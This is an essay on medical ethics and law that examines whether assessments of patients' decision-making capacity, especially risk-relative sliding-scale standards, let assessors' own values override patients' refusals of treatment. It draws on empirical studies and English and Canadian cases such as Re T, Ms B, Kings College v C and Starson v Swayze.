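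Values can enter an estimate of risk through the choice of measure. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, report that between 1950 and 1970 coal mines became much safer by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous by deaths per employee. A government that needs a certain amount of coal may reasonably prefer the first measure, and a union leader the second. Both statistics are true, but the choice between them largely determines whether the mines are judged to have improved.

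A surgeon might judge the risk of an amputation by deaths within a month, while the patient wonders whether she will still be able to live alone in five years. More generally, Kunreuther and Slovic found that experts tend to equate risk with expected deaths per year, whereas laypeople also consider dread, control, fairness and whether the risk is voluntary. They argue that these concerns are legitimate. If they are right, a patient who dreads amputation more than the mortality figures seem to warrant may still understand those figures.

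Wording can also affect how people judge a risk, even when the measure stays the same. Kunreuther and Slovic describe an experiment in which people imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. The researchers told some of them how many patients survived, for example that 68% were alive a year after surgery, and told others how many died, in this case 32%. The share who chose radiation was 44% under one description and 18% under the other, and the effect was as strong among physicians as among laypeople. A doctor's sense of how dangerous a refusal is may therefore depend on whether he last read survival rates or death rates, though the experiment is not evidence that doctors and patients have different values.

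Kunreuther and Slovic go further and say that although dangers are real, there is no such thing as "real risk" or "objective risk". That conclusion does not follow from the evidence. The number of miners who died does not depend on anyone's point of view, and a patient who believes that her infected leg is harmless is mistaken whatever she values. Hansson (2010), in *Risk*, argues that risk is neither wholly objective nor wholly subjective, and that the real task is to identify the facts and values in a statement about risk and understand how they combine. Hermansson (2012), in *Defending the Conception of "Objective Risk"*, accepts that describing a risk involves value judgments but argues that analysts should keep objectivity as an ideal.

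In a European research project summarised by CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, the philosopher Niklas Möller argued that risk and safety are "thick concepts", which describe and evaluate at the same time, as cruelty and courage do. He also argued that nobody can reduce them to purely descriptive concepts. The amputation example suggests that this view is compatible with Hansson's advice to separate the facts from the values. A doctor can tell the patient the four probabilities without taking a position on the value of a leg, but he has to take one to tell her that refusing is the riskier choice.

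Premise 3 is almost harmless when one option gives the patient a better chance of everything she might want. For example, the operation to save the leg and the refusal of all treatment can each end in life with both legs or in death, but the operation gives an 80% chance of the better outcome and refusal only 40%. Anyone who would rather live with both legs than die has to rank the operation higher, at least on these outcomes. The premise matters most when the patient must give up one good thing for another, such as a leg for a better chance of survival.

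According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of industrial risk assessment often complain that hidden values make assessors too willing to accept risk. Saks and Wicclair, who criticize the sliding scale, have the opposite fear, that a doctor's values will make him too reluctant to let a patient take a risk. Because an assessor's values can push an estimate in either direction, a policy of erring on the side of caution would not remove their influence.

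### Are some harms bad on nearly any view?

Defenders of the sliding scale can accept that values enter an estimate of risk and still deny that this matters. An assessor who treats death and lasting pain as harms is making a value judgment, but almost any reasonable person would agree with it, so the values are not just his own.

This reply does restrain assessors. If an assessor is a keen runner who thinks life with one leg is barely worth living, a shared standard rightly bars him from applying that opinion to somebody else. The reply also handles the simplest cases. If a patient refuses a safe procedure that would restore her to full health and frustrate none of her other aims, her assessor hardly needs to ask whose values make the refusal dangerous.

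People who agree about which things are harms may still disagree about how to trade one against another. A patient who wants to stop life-sustaining treatment because she is in constant pain must choose between pain and death. Reasonable people agree that both are terrible but disagree about which is worse.

A sliding scale also depends on how much worse an option is. Suppose that all reasonable people set the value of life with one leg somewhere between 0.6 and 0.95. They would agree that refusing the amputation is the riskier choice, but some would put the loss from refusing at 0.17 and others at about 0.50. In the earlier model, a patient would need an ability of about 0.49 to refuse under the first figure and about 0.65 under the second. A hospital could pick a number in the middle so that its assessors at least treated patients alike. But the number would be the hospital's choice, and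 a patient with an ability of 0.55 could gain or lose the right to refuse because of it.

The reply also doesn't help a patient with unusual values. If she honestly puts life with one leg at 0.4, she disagrees with nearly everyone instead of with one doctor, and she still needs greater decision-making ability to refuse than her own view of the risk would require. It may be better to be overruled by the values of a whole society than by those of whichever psychiatrist is on duty. But decisional authority matters most to people whose choices others find hard to understand, since other people's choices are unlikely to be interfered with.

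Kunreuther and Slovic's remedy for disputes about technological risk goes beyond shared values. They want the public to help assess risks and decide what to do about them. For hazardous waste sites, they describe guidelines under which local residents investigate a proposal, negotiate its terms and may refuse to host the site. Patients could similarly help a hospital decide how its assessors should rate common outcomes, which would probably make the ratings fairer. The right to refuse is harder to carry over, because a town may turn down a waste site however safe the experts say it is, whereas on a sliding scale the experts' estimate helps determine whether the patient may refuse.

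### Is capacity evaluative in any case?

Another reply is that assessments would still involve values if risk were left out. Banner and Szmukler (2013), in *‘Radical Interpretation’ and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, argue that assessors in difficult cases have to evaluate patients' beliefs and values as well as their reasoning. They discuss the Mental Capacity Act 2005, the capacity statute for England and Wales, which is meant to test how people reach decisions and not what they decide. Suppose a patient has a paranoid delusion that his doctors mean to harm him and refuses a treatment that might save his life. His refusal follows logically from his belief. Assessors could disagree about whether he has reasoned with the relevant information or has failed to weigh it because he cannot see that the belief is false, and the test alone does not settle the disagreement.

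Many cases are easier than this. In a study of newly admitted psychiatric inpatients that Szmukler helped conduct, 60% of those judged to lack capacity clearly did not understand the proposed treatment, could not retain the information long enough, or could not make a choice. Banner and Szmukler are concerned with patients who can do all these things but whose thinking still seems to have gone wrong.

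To help with such cases, Banner and Szmukler borrow an idea from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we can understand another person only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true and fit together. An assessor can then look for places where a patient's beliefs depart sharply from his other beliefs or from the world he and the assessor share. Their example, a composite of several real patients, is Mr Blythe, a 52-year-old financial adviser who refuses psychiatric treatment. He has been spending heavily and ringing clients in the early hours with investment ideas. He has a plausible answer to each of the clinician's questions, but he hasn't considered that clients woken at one in the morning may take their money elsewhere. He is also certain that he is about to make a fortune, which his modest record doesn't support. Banner and Szmukler think this may indicate a lack of capacity,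 though they don't claim to settle the case.

They argue persuasively that such a judgment can be evaluative without being arbitrary. An assessor can give reasons for it, which colleagues, relatives or a court can examine. The same is true of estimates of risk. If an assessor rates life with one leg at 0.05 because he finds amputees upsetting, his estimate is bad, and others can explain why.

But evaluating a person's thinking differs from evaluating the results of a choice. When Mr Blythe rings clients at night, he defeats his own purpose, and an assessor can see this without judging how much money matters. The woman who values life with one leg at 0.4 may have held that view for decades, know several amputees and understand her chances exactly. Nothing in Davidson's approach counts against her. An assessor who requires more ability from her because he would have said 0.9 is making an additional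 value judgment about the outcome, which the need to evaluate her thinking does not justify.

The two kinds are sometimes hard to distinguish. Banner and Szmukler also count it against Mr Blythe that he has begun to put work before his family, which they call a marked change in values with potentially serious consequences. Such a change may be a symptom, but people also change their priorities for good reasons, especially when they are ill. An assessor who investigates only the changes he considers serious is relying on his own ranking of harms.

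Banner and Szmukler recommend checking a clinician's judgment against other people's. They cite a proposal by the philosophers Fabian Freyenhagen and Tom O'Shea for institutional oversight that would include people with mental disorders and those close to them. Such a group could expose a doctor's prejudices, and its members might know much more than the doctor about living with a disability. But they could not find out how much this woman's leg is worth to her by agreeing on a figure among themselves.

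## Do assessors in practice judge capacity by whether they agree?

If capacity depends partly on agreement, we would expect patients who disagree with their doctors to lose the right to decide more often than patients who agree. Researchers have found signs of this in hospitals, but the pattern has more than one possible cause. Disagreement can be a trigger, where a refusal prompts an assessment that the patient passes or fails on her abilities. It can also be a criterion, where the assessor counts it against her or demands more ability because of it. Buchanan and Brock's sliding scale makes it a criterion, and the objection is mainly to that use. A doctor who treats disagreement only as a trigger can say that he holds everyone he assesses to the same standard.

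### Going home from hospital

*Going home?* (Poole, Bond and colleagues, 2014) studied how staff on three hospital wards in the north of England decided whether people with dementia could return home. In 2008 and 2009 the researchers sat in on ward rounds and team meetings, read medical notes and held 92 interviews. They compiled detailed histories of 29 patients, all with some cognitive impairment. The clinical teams concluded that 13 had capacity to decide where to live and 16 did not. Of the 13, nine went home and four went into care homes. Of the 16, one went home, 14 went into care homes and one died in hospital.

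Poole and colleagues report that a team was likely to find a patient incapable if the patient disagreed with it. One example is a 74-year-old they call Mr Collier, who lived alone in a squalid home and wanted to return. When staff offered him carers or sheltered housing, he refused or put them off for a week or two. A social worker said he had a good façade but could not understand what was safe. The team found that he lacked capacity, and he went to a care home on the other side of the city. Three months later he said he felt tricked. His average score on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short cognitive test, was 28 out of 30, the highest in the study. Mr Saddler averaged 14, but his team found that he had capacity, and he went into nursing care.

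Poole and colleagues conclude that worries about the outcome drove Mr Collier's assessment more than his mental functioning did. They may be right, but a high score on a short test does not prove that he had capacity. The psychiatrists interviewed for *Difficult Capacity Cases* describe patients, typically with alcohol-related brain damage or certain dementias, who speak convincingly about their plans but cannot carry them out. They warn that brief assessments miss this problem. A man who keeps saying he will accept help next week could be one of these patients, or he could prefer a dirty home to a care home and have learned not to argue with social workers.

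Across the whole group, the patients whom teams found incapable were more impaired, with a mean score of 15 against 20. Impairment can itself cause disagreement. Mrs Carter, who was 90, said nobody came to help her at home. According to her daughter, somebody came three times a day to give her medication, and her grandsons put out meals she didn't eat. On a home visit, Mrs Carter could not work out how full to fill the kettle. Someone in her position may reject care because she doesn't know she needs it, so incapacity and disagreement would often occur together even if every assessor were scrupulous.

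The study cannot separate these explanations. Poole and colleagues do not report how many patients disagreed with their teams, and they chose the 29 to cover a range of circumstances, so their figures cannot be used to calculate how much more often dissenters lost the right to decide. The study is better evidence of how staff understood their own practice. A trainee in geriatric medicine told a focus group that staff do not routinely check whether placid patients have the capacity to agree with a care plan: "we only assess their capacity if they don't". The trainee added that this was not necessarily right.

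Poole and colleagues also cite Mujic and colleagues, whose 2009 study linked disagreement to findings of incapacity among older inpatients. Hospital staff had already referred those patients to a psychiatric service. If staff tended to refer patients who were refusing something, the sample would provide little evidence about impaired patients who agreed.

### Is it fair to assess only people who refuse?

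The trainee was describing a trigger for assessment, and several ethicists defend such triggers. Berghmans, quoted by Berens and Kim, wrote in 2001 that a patient's disagreement with the physician may prompt an assessment, but warned against confusing this with "lowering the bar" for incapacity. Brudney and Siegler argued in 2015 that the greater the risk to the patient, the more reason a doctor has to think about capacity. Den Hartogh thinks the alternative is worse because doctors would have to examine everyone's competence, even without reason to doubt it, which he calls "paternalistic in the extreme".

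This defence works well for a single patient. If a woman with mild dementia accepts an operation and her surgeon is right to recommend it, testing her capacity takes time, may humiliate her and will rarely change what happens.

The effect across a whole hospital is more troubling. Suppose surgeons offer an operation to 400 older patients, of whom 320 accept and 80 refuse, and a quarter of each group lack capacity. If doctors assess only the patients who refuse, and make no mistakes, they will find 20 people incapable. Another 80 people who lack capacity will have surgery based on invalid consent. A researcher who read the records would find that every patient declared incapable had refused, even though the doctors had not used disagreement as a criterion.

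Any mistakes in the assessment also affect only the patients who refuse, because nobody tests those who accept. If the assessment wrongly fails one capable person in ten, six of the 60 capable patients who refused will lose the right to decide, while none of the 240 capable patients who accepted will.

Using refusal as a trigger for assessment is still fairer than using a sliding scale. In the earlier worked example, a patient with an ability of 0.55 lacked the capacity to refuse because her refusal raised the requirement to 0.7. If the requirement had stayed at 0.5 whatever she chose, her refusal would have led to an assessment, which she would have passed. If the assessor is accurate, selective assessment does not penalise a clearly able patient for disagreeing. But a patient who agrees avoids any risk of losing the right to decide.

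The assumption that a quarter of patients who accept treatment lack capacity is plausible. *Medical Decision-Making Incapacity among Newly Diagnosed Older Patients with Hematological Malignancy* reports on 114 older patients with blood cancers who were receiving their first chemotherapy, 28 of whom (24.6%) fell short of full competence in a structured interview. Half of the 28 missed it by only one level, but seven were at the lowest level. However, *End-of-life decision-making capacity in an elderly patient with schizophrenia and terminal cancer*, a case report, warns that formal assessments can over-diagnose incapacity, and repeats a suggestion that clinicians presume capacity in patients who are willing to accept treatment.

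Doctors say they would question the capacity of some patients who agree to treatment. For *Medical decision-making capacity*, Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues (2014) sent a questionnaire to 3,500 physicians in Switzerland and analysed 763 replies. Of these physicians, 43% said that a patient's disagreement with their recommendation would raise the question of capacity in most cases or always. The figure was 64% for a desperate patient who agrees immediately to everything, and 82% for a patient whose decision they found incomprehensible. These answers are self-reports, and with a response rate of 22%, the survey probably over-represents physicians interested in the subject.

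Whether staff seek a capacity assessment can depend more on what they want from the patient than on how much danger the patient is in. One psychiatrist in *Difficult Capacity Cases* described angry patients, probably impaired by drugs or withdrawal, whom hospital teams allowed to discharge themselves without asking a psychiatrist to see them. Leaving hospital in that state is risky, but the teams were glad to see them go. Brudney and Siegler's defence assumes that risk to the patient prompts the assessment, so it does not cover cases where staff don't request one because the patient's choice suits them.

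Patients may not know they are being assessed. Talukdar (2021), in *Undisclosed probing into decision-making capacity*, reports that case law in England and Wales directs doctors to tell patients, but it is unclear how far they do so. He would leave doctors some discretion, since an explanation can antagonise a patient and make treatment harder. In the Swiss survey, about six in ten of the physicians who answered the question said they never or rarely told patients about an explicit assessment. A patient who thinks she is only explaining her refusal may speak less carefully than if she knew her right to refuse depended on the conversation.

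A psychiatric nurse whom Poole and colleagues interviewed suggested routinely assessing every patient on the ward. This would remove the bias in who gets tested, but it has the drawback that den Hartogh objects to. It would also help some patients who agree. A confused patient who goes quietly into a care home may never get the best-interests decision that the law in England and Wales requires, because everyone has treated her acquiescence as consent.

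### Do doctors demand more ability from people who refuse?

In a 2006 video experiment, Kim, Caine, Swan and Appelbaum tested whether clinicians follow a risk-sensitive standard. Berens and Kim cite it as evidence that clinicians widely accept and use such a standard. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, which Scott Kim also co-wrote, adds that individual clinicians varied considerably. A patient's right to refuse may therefore depend on which clinician assesses her.

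The Swiss survey suggests that clinicians' general opinions are a poor guide to the standards they would apply. Hermann and colleagues found that 74% of physicians considered the severity of a decision's consequences relevant to evaluating capacity. The survey then described a cancer patient whose capacity was in doubt. Chemotherapy offered him a 70% chance of stopping the tumour without recurrence, and if untreated he would probably die within months. Only 32% of physicians would demand more mental ability if he refused than if he accepted, while 67% would demand the same. Even among physicians who had called consequences very relevant, only 41% set a higher standard for refusal.

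Hermann and colleagues suggest that the vignette made the asymmetry between accepting and refusing more obvious, and so less appealing. Some physicians may also have meant that serious consequences call for a more careful check, which is the evidence version of the sliding scale. The vignette would have missed this view because it covered only the level of ability. Either way, about a third of these physicians openly endorse the rule that critics object to.

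*Difficult Capacity Cases* reports interviews with 26 psychiatrists in England, Scotland and New Zealand about their hardest cases, 73 in all. The psychiatrists were also divided. Several said they raised the threshold as risk increased. Others wanted stronger evidence of the same level of ability, and some worried that a risky choice forced a patient to prove her capacity even though the law presumes it. Because the interviews focused on difficult cases, they can't show how often any of this happens in routine assessments.

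Doctors can also use disagreement as a criterion without a sliding scale, by treating the choice itself as evidence of incapacity. For *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry*, Sjöstrand, Karlsson and colleagues (2015) interviewed eight psychiatrists in the Stockholm area. The psychiatrists typically assumed that psychiatric patients who rejected treatment were not competent. One said this of patients with paranoid schizophrenia who hear voices and feel pursued. But another thought that asking for medication despite a serious disorder and delusions was a sort of decisional capacity. The psychiatrists assumed that patients with physical illnesses who ignored medical advice understood the consequences and were being imprudent.

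Delusions can destroy a person's ability to weigh up a treatment, so some of these refusals probably were incompetent. But drawing opposite conclusions from similar symptoms depending on the patient's answer is hard to justify. The psychiatrists did not always do this. One described judging a young woman competent to refuse antidepressants, despite signs of serious illness, because she had listened to other views and taken them into account.

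These psychiatrists were probably not acting in bad faith. Swedish law allows involuntary psychiatric treatment without a finding of incapacity if the patient refuses care and meets the other conditions, so they did not need to call a patient incapable to overrule her. They seem to have sincerely believed that someone who refused help she badly needed could not be deciding properly. Eight interviews can show that some psychiatrists reason this way, but not how many do.

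The clearest use of agreement as a criterion comes from another question in the Swiss survey, in which the cancer patient asks for assisted suicide. Of the physicians surveyed, 16% said that before deeming him capable they would have to be personally convinced that this was the best option available for him. Hermann and colleagues point out that a physician is free to refuse to assist but should not call a patient incompetent for that reason. Some respondents may have confused whether the patient was capable with whether they would assist him. Assisted suicide is also unusually divisive, so the figure is weak evidence of how physicians judge capacity for decisions such as whether to have an operation.

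### Do different assessors reach different verdicts?

A further analysis of the Swiss survey compared physicians' personal values with the standards they said they used. Physicians who placed more value on achievement, controlling resources, protecting their public image and not upsetting other people were more likely to apply stricter standards to riskier interventions. Those who placed more value on pleasure, obeying rules and concern for all people were more likely to apply the same standard whatever the consequences. About a quarter of respondents did not recognise that their values affected their assessments.

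These results support the suspicion that the standard depends partly on who applies it. But the analysis concerns physicians' choice of standard, and does not show that any of them found a patient incapable because the patient's values differed from their own. The two groups also do not correspond neatly to paternalists and defenders of autonomy, since a physician who values rules might use a fixed standard because she thinks the rules require one.

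Some of the psychiatrists in *Difficult Capacity Cases* described a more direct connection. One reported being more willing than many colleagues to find patients capable, probably because of valuing autonomy more. Another refused to assess women seeking late terminations of pregnancy and asked a colleague to do it, because strong personal beliefs would influence the result. The interviewees also noticed bias in the teams that called them in. One team had cared for a motherless young man with a chronic illness for many years, and a psychiatrist suspected that its members wanted him found incapable so that they could make his end-of-life decisions.

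The psychiatrists did not always side with the doctors who consulted them. One patient with an old leg injury asked for an amputation, although his surgeon preferred to avoid one. The psychiatrist thought the patient was giving enormous weight to winning the argument, but that this was entirely in character, and found that he had capacity. He had the amputation and did very well in rehabilitation, partly because he wanted to prove he had been right.

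If assessors' values or methods affect their verdicts, two assessors should sometimes disagree about the same patient. This happened with Mrs Gardiner, a 79-year-old in Poole and colleagues' study. A consultant recorded that she could understand, retain and weigh the information she needed to accept residential care. A psychiatric nurse recorded that she could not retain information and would not have capacity that day. Mrs Gardiner had recurrent infections, and her abilities may have changed between the two assessments, so the assessors' values need not explain the difference. Her team eventually decided that she had capacity, and she went home.

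To measure this kind of disagreement, researchers need several assessors to judge the same evidence. *Project DECIDE II*, a trial of support for people with dementia who are making advance care plans, plans to do this. Dementia care managers will record conversations with consenting patients, and a physician or psychotherapist will then judge capacity from the recordings. The researchers will also ask professionals to judge a written case online. Comparing the judgments should show how often assessors disagree, but not whether their values are the reason, unless the researchers also ask about those values.

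The Swiss survey gives some reason to expect disagreement. Of the physicians who carried out explicit assessments, 93% used unstructured interviews with their own questions, and hardly any used an instrument designed to measure capacity.

### Do lay people judge consent by the quality of the choice?

Ordinary people seem more willing than some of these clinicians to let a bad decision stand. For their first study in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022) recruited 450 people online and analysed the answers of the 364 who passed attention checks. Each participant read one story in which somebody agreed to surgery, sex or a police search. In the surgical story, Marvin has ankle pain and agrees to an elective operation. Some participants read that he weighed the pros and cons, others that he was able to but didn't bother, and others that he was completely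 incapable of it.

Participants were less likely to regard consent as valid when the person lacked the ability to decide well, but not when the person had that ability and failed to use it. In a second study, this held even when the decision was irrational and did not reflect what the person really wanted.

Participants in these experiments are told whether the person is capable. Real assessors have to work that out, and they may do so partly by looking at the person's choice. In the first study, everyone the participants judge says yes, so it can't show whether participants would have required more ability from someone who said no.

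*Capacity and medical decision making in first and third person perspectives* (2024), an article from the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School, reports that people approach the question of capacity differently when they imagine themselves as the patient than when they imagine a stranger. It also describes growing evidence that ordinary people consider more than a person's cognitive abilities when they judge whether a decision should stand.

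People may also be less tolerant of a poor choice when they are responsible for the person making it. Poole and colleagues held a focus group with three family carers and two people who supported carers, and found that the carers were naturally inclined to stress safety. One carer defined capacity as being capable of making a safe decision, which would mean that nobody could have the capacity to make a dangerous choice. Opinions like this can reach the assessor, since 70% of the Swiss physicians said information from relatives was important in judging capacity.

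## How has the law tried to separate capacity from the wisdom of a choice?

Courts in England and Canada reject the idea that capacity means the ability to make a safe decision. Judges and legislators have tried to devise tests that an assessor can apply without asking whether the choice is good, and judges have then had to decide whether assessors applied them that way.

### From *Re T* to the Mental Capacity Act

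In *Re T* (1992), the English Court of Appeal considered the case of a critically ill woman who had refused a blood transfusion. Talukdar (2020), in *Ensuring Risk Awareness of Vulnerable Patients in the Post-Montgomery Era*, notes that her mother seems to have influenced her. Lord Donaldson wrote that an adult with no mental incapacity has an absolute right to refuse treatment, even for irrational reasons or for none. He also wrote, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

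The two statements are compatible, but the second weakens the first. A capable patient needs no good reasons for her choice, but she needs more ability to count as capable when much is at stake. Donaldson's rule refers to the stakes of the decision, so read literally it requires as much ability to accept a transfusion as to refuse one. In *Re MB* (1997), Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss repeated that graver consequences require greater competence.

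The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, came to doubt this rule. Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin, in *Risk and Capacity*, trace this change through two consultation papers of 1993. In the first, the Commission proposed that a patient need only understand the relevant information "in broad terms", and thought this was consistent with asking for more understanding when the consequences were grave. In the second, it had difficulty with the idea of "greater capacity", as distinct from the ability to understand more information. Someone considering heart surgery has more to understand than someone choosing an antibiotic, but on this view a broad understanding is enough for both.

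In its 1995 report, the Commission distinguished three kinds of test for capacity. Under a status test, capacity depends on what group a person belongs to, such as people under a certain age. Under an outcome test, it depends on what the person decides, and under a functional test, on whether the person has the abilities needed to decide. The Commission rejected outcome tests, under which an assessor may classify any decision he disagrees with as incompetent.

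Parliament adopted a functional test in the Mental Capacity Act 2005. A person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves him unable to do any one of four things: understand the information relevant to the decision, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Assessors must presume that he has capacity and take all practicable steps to help him decide before concluding that he can't. Anyone who claims in court that a person lacks capacity must prove it on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not).

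Section 1(4) adds that nobody is to be treated as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". Shipsides and colleagues stress the word "merely", which some training materials leave out. The section stops an assessor from finding incapacity solely because of the outcome, but does not require the assessor to ignore the outcome. Section 1(4) alone would therefore not have protected the patient in the earlier example, because her refusal counted against her only in combination with her limited ability.

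### Ms B and the demand for reasons

Three years before the Act, the High Court decided the case of Ms B, a 43-year-old woman. A haemorrhage in her spine had paralysed her from the neck down, and she wanted her doctors to switch off the ventilator that kept her alive. According to CASCAIDr's *B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2017), two independent psychiatric assessments first found that she had capacity, and the hospital began preparing to do as she asked. The psychiatrists then changed their minds, and the ventilator stayed on. The timing suggests that the prospect of her death may have affected their view of her abilities, though they could also have had second thoughts about her mental state.

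Butler-Sloss held that Ms B had capacity. The Independent's *Miss B* reports that she called the continued treatment an unlawful trespass and awarded £100 in damages. She advised doctors not to let strong disagreement with a patient's decision cloud their judgment of her capacity, because it might reflect different values. She also held that doctors who felt unable to carry out a capable patient's wishes must find a doctor who would. A doctor who feels unable to switch off a ventilator can therefore step aside without declaring the patient incapable.

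The judge still examined Ms B's reasons closely. *Comment on Re B*, from a journal symposium on the case, points out that this is hard to reconcile with earlier rulings that a capable patient may refuse treatment for no reason at all. Such an inquiry helps a patient who can explain herself as well as Ms B, but one with equally firm wishes who dislikes explaining them may do worse, even if the judge never considers whether her reasons are good. Judges can hardly avoid asking about reasons, however, because a patient's reasons are often the best evidence of whether she can weigh information.

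### Weighing a fact and giving it no weight

The ability to use or weigh information leaves more room for an assessor's own values than the other three abilities in the 2005 Act. It was the only ability in dispute in *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V*, which Mr Justice MacDonald (2015) decided. A woman known as C had damaged her kidneys in a suicide attempt and refused further dialysis. Without it she would probably die within five to ten days. One of her doctors put her kidneys' chance of recovery at 85% to 95%, but said it was falling as the weeks passed.

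C had built her life around her looks, money and what she called a "sparkly" lifestyle. She had recently lost her home, her business and a long relationship, and did not want to grow old, be poor or depend on dialysis. Earlier that year she had refused medication for breast cancer, saying it made her fat, and nobody seems to have questioned her capacity then.

Two psychiatrists concluded that C could not weigh the information about dialysis. The first, Dr R, said she had not reached a "balanced, nuanced, used and weighed position". The second, Professor P, said she could not consider alternative futures or see things from her daughters' point of view. A third psychiatrist found that she had capacity, but he did not explain in his report how he reached that conclusion. C's two elder daughters believed she had fully thought through her refusal and that it was in keeping with the values she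 had always held.

The first two psychiatrists seem to have let the outcome of C's decision affect their assessment of her capacity when they inferred from her indifference to a good prognosis that she was unable to weigh it. MacDonald replied that a person who can weigh a piece of information may decide to give it no weight. To find out whether C had done this, he went through her medical records and what she had told others. She had said to one psychiatrist that she knew she could get better but did not want to. Her doctors had also been less consistently optimistic than the psychiatrists supposed. The day before one of her refusals, a doctor had told her that nobody could predict how long recovery would take or how complete it would be.

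MacDonald held that the hospital had not proved incapacity, and he worried that Dr R had set the test too high. According to *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V*, a commentary by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, C died before MacDonald published his reasons.

His distinction is the right answer to the objection that an assessor's values decide the verdict. It would protect the woman who thinks life with one leg is worth less than half as much as life with two, because how much a leg matters is for her to decide. But the distinction is hard to apply. MacDonald called the case finely balanced and accepted that several interpretations of the evidence were reasonable, so another judge might have ruled against C without misstating the law. Much depends on who has the burden of proof when the evidence is this close.

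In *Starson v. Swayze* (2003), the judges of the Supreme Court of Canada agreed on the rule but split six to three over whether a tribunal had broken it. Scott Starson had no formal training in physics but had published in the field, and physicists let him use the title of professor. He was in a psychiatric hospital after being found not criminally responsible for making death threats. His doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder and proposed several drugs, including antipsychotics. He refused them because earlier drugs had dulled his thinking and stopped him from working, and he said that being made normal would be "worse than death".

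Under Ontario law, a patient has capacity if he can understand the relevant information and appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of his decision. Starson's doctor found him incapable, and the province's Consent and Capacity Board agreed. The Board thought he was in "almost total" denial of his disorder and could not appreciate the possible benefits of treatment, perhaps including a return to his scientific work.

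Justice Major, for the majority, held that this last benefit had no basis in the evidence, which suggested that the drugs would prevent Starson from doing physics. He also found that Starson knew his mind worked abnormally, though Starson did not call this an illness. Nobody at the hearing had asked Starson whether he understood that his condition might get worse without treatment. Major concluded that the Board had let its own idea of Starson's best interests influence its finding, and quoted another judge's remark that "the right knowingly to be foolish is not unimportant".

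Chief Justice McLachlin, dissenting, agreed that a patient may reject his doctors' diagnosis and act against his own interests. But she thought the Board had evidence that Starson's delusions prevented him from relating the information to himself. He had told a doctor that the drugs had no benefits and that he was leading efforts that would eventually make a starship possible. The Board had written of his situation "with great sadness", which she read as ordinary sympathy expressed before its analysis began.

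McLachlin's point about the sadness is fair, because a tribunal can pity a man and still judge his abilities accurately. The Board's claim about Starson's scientific work is better evidence for the majority, because the Board counted as a benefit something he expected the drugs to destroy. His belief that medication had no benefit is harder to interpret. It might have been a delusion, or a conclusion he drew, perhaps too confidently, from years of taking drugs that made him miserable.

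### A judge who sympathised with the choice

KK was an 82-year-old widow with Parkinson's disease, vascular dementia and paralysis down her left side. She wanted to leave a nursing home and return to her rented bungalow. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *CC v KK & STCC*, a commentary that reproduces much of the 2012 judgment, every professional involved and an independent psychiatrist thought she lacked the capacity to decide where to live. Over about seven months at home, she had used an emergency call service 1,097 times and had eaten and drunk too little.

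After hearing the woman's evidence, Mr Justice Baker disagreed with all the professionals who thought she lacked capacity. She knew that she needed carers four times a day and that nights alone would be more dangerous. "If I fall over and die on the floor," she said, "then I die on the floor". He saw a real danger that professionals and the court would give too much weight to their own views of her physical safety and too little to her views of her emotional needs. If they did, they would be deciding what was best for her and calling it an assessment of capacity.

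Baker also faulted the assessment because the local authority had never told KK what support she could have at home. It had in effect asked her to choose between the nursing home and a bungalow with little or no help, when she needed to compare the nursing home with a return home that included all practicable support. Assessors who don't describe the options properly may mistake a person's lack of information for a lack of understanding.

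39 Essex Chambers say assessors must not reason that a person is more likely to have capacity the closer her views are to their own. Baker's judgment may not be entirely free of this reasoning. He wrote that there is no place like home, and that many, probably most, people in KK's position would accept the risk of a fall as she did. His agreement may have helped her case, although he warned himself against sympathy for her wish to go home and had good evidence of her abilities, such as her decision to skip some visits to the bungalow in bad weather. C's refusal is a harder test of the law because MacDonald upheld it while accepting that it would horrify many people.

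### Does the 2005 Act contain a sliding scale?

Judges still warn against paternalism. In *London Borough of Tower Hamlets v PB* (2020), Mr Justice Hayden said that misguided paternalism "has no place in the Court of Protection", the court that decides cases under the Act. But neither he nor the Act settles whether assessors may raise the standard for capacity when the consequences are grave.

Shipsides and colleagues argue that the Mental Capacity Act 2005 does not allow a higher standard of capacity for riskier decisions. The Act defines capacity once, for every decision it covers, and its wording does not require more ability when the risk is greater. They think the Act also rules out requiring stronger evidence when the risk is greater, at least in court. In 1993 the Law Commission had assumed that the ordinary civil standard of proof already became stricter as the consequences became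 graver. But in a 2008 House of Lords case about taking a child from its parents, Lady Hale held that the seriousness of the consequences should make no difference to the standard of proof, and Lord Hoffmann wrote that there is only one civil standard. The House of Lords was then the highest court, and the 2005 Act uses the civil standard, so a judge cannot require stronger proof just because a choice is dangerous.

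Shipsides and colleagues find three other ways for risk to affect an assessment. The first is through the information a person must understand, which under the Act includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. They imagine two men with similar head injuries who each want to make a risky investment. One would stake a tiny fraction of his savings and the other nearly everything he has. The second man has to understand how a loss would affect his ability to pay for his future care, so he may lack capacity when the first does not, even if their abilities are identical.

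This route treats accepting and refusing alike, because the person must understand the consequences of both. It also depends on the decision's complexity, which is only a rough guide to its risk. Refusing dialysis is extremely dangerous, but its main consequence is easy to understand. Shipsides and colleagues admit that the standard does not respond to risk in such cases, which a supporter of the sliding scale will see as a serious gap.

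They also argue that Saks's question about who defines harm is no objection to the Act, because an assessor only has to identify the consequences, not say whether they are harmful. This is largely right, but nobody can list every consequence, and the courts require a person to weigh only the salient ones, so somebody has to choose which those are. 39 Essex Chambers acknowledge that identifying the relevant information can be "a somewhat subjective exercise". Professor P included the effect on C's daughters in what C had to weigh, and another psychiatrist might have left it out. An assessor's values can therefore affect how much a person must understand, but they should not affect what the person concludes from it.

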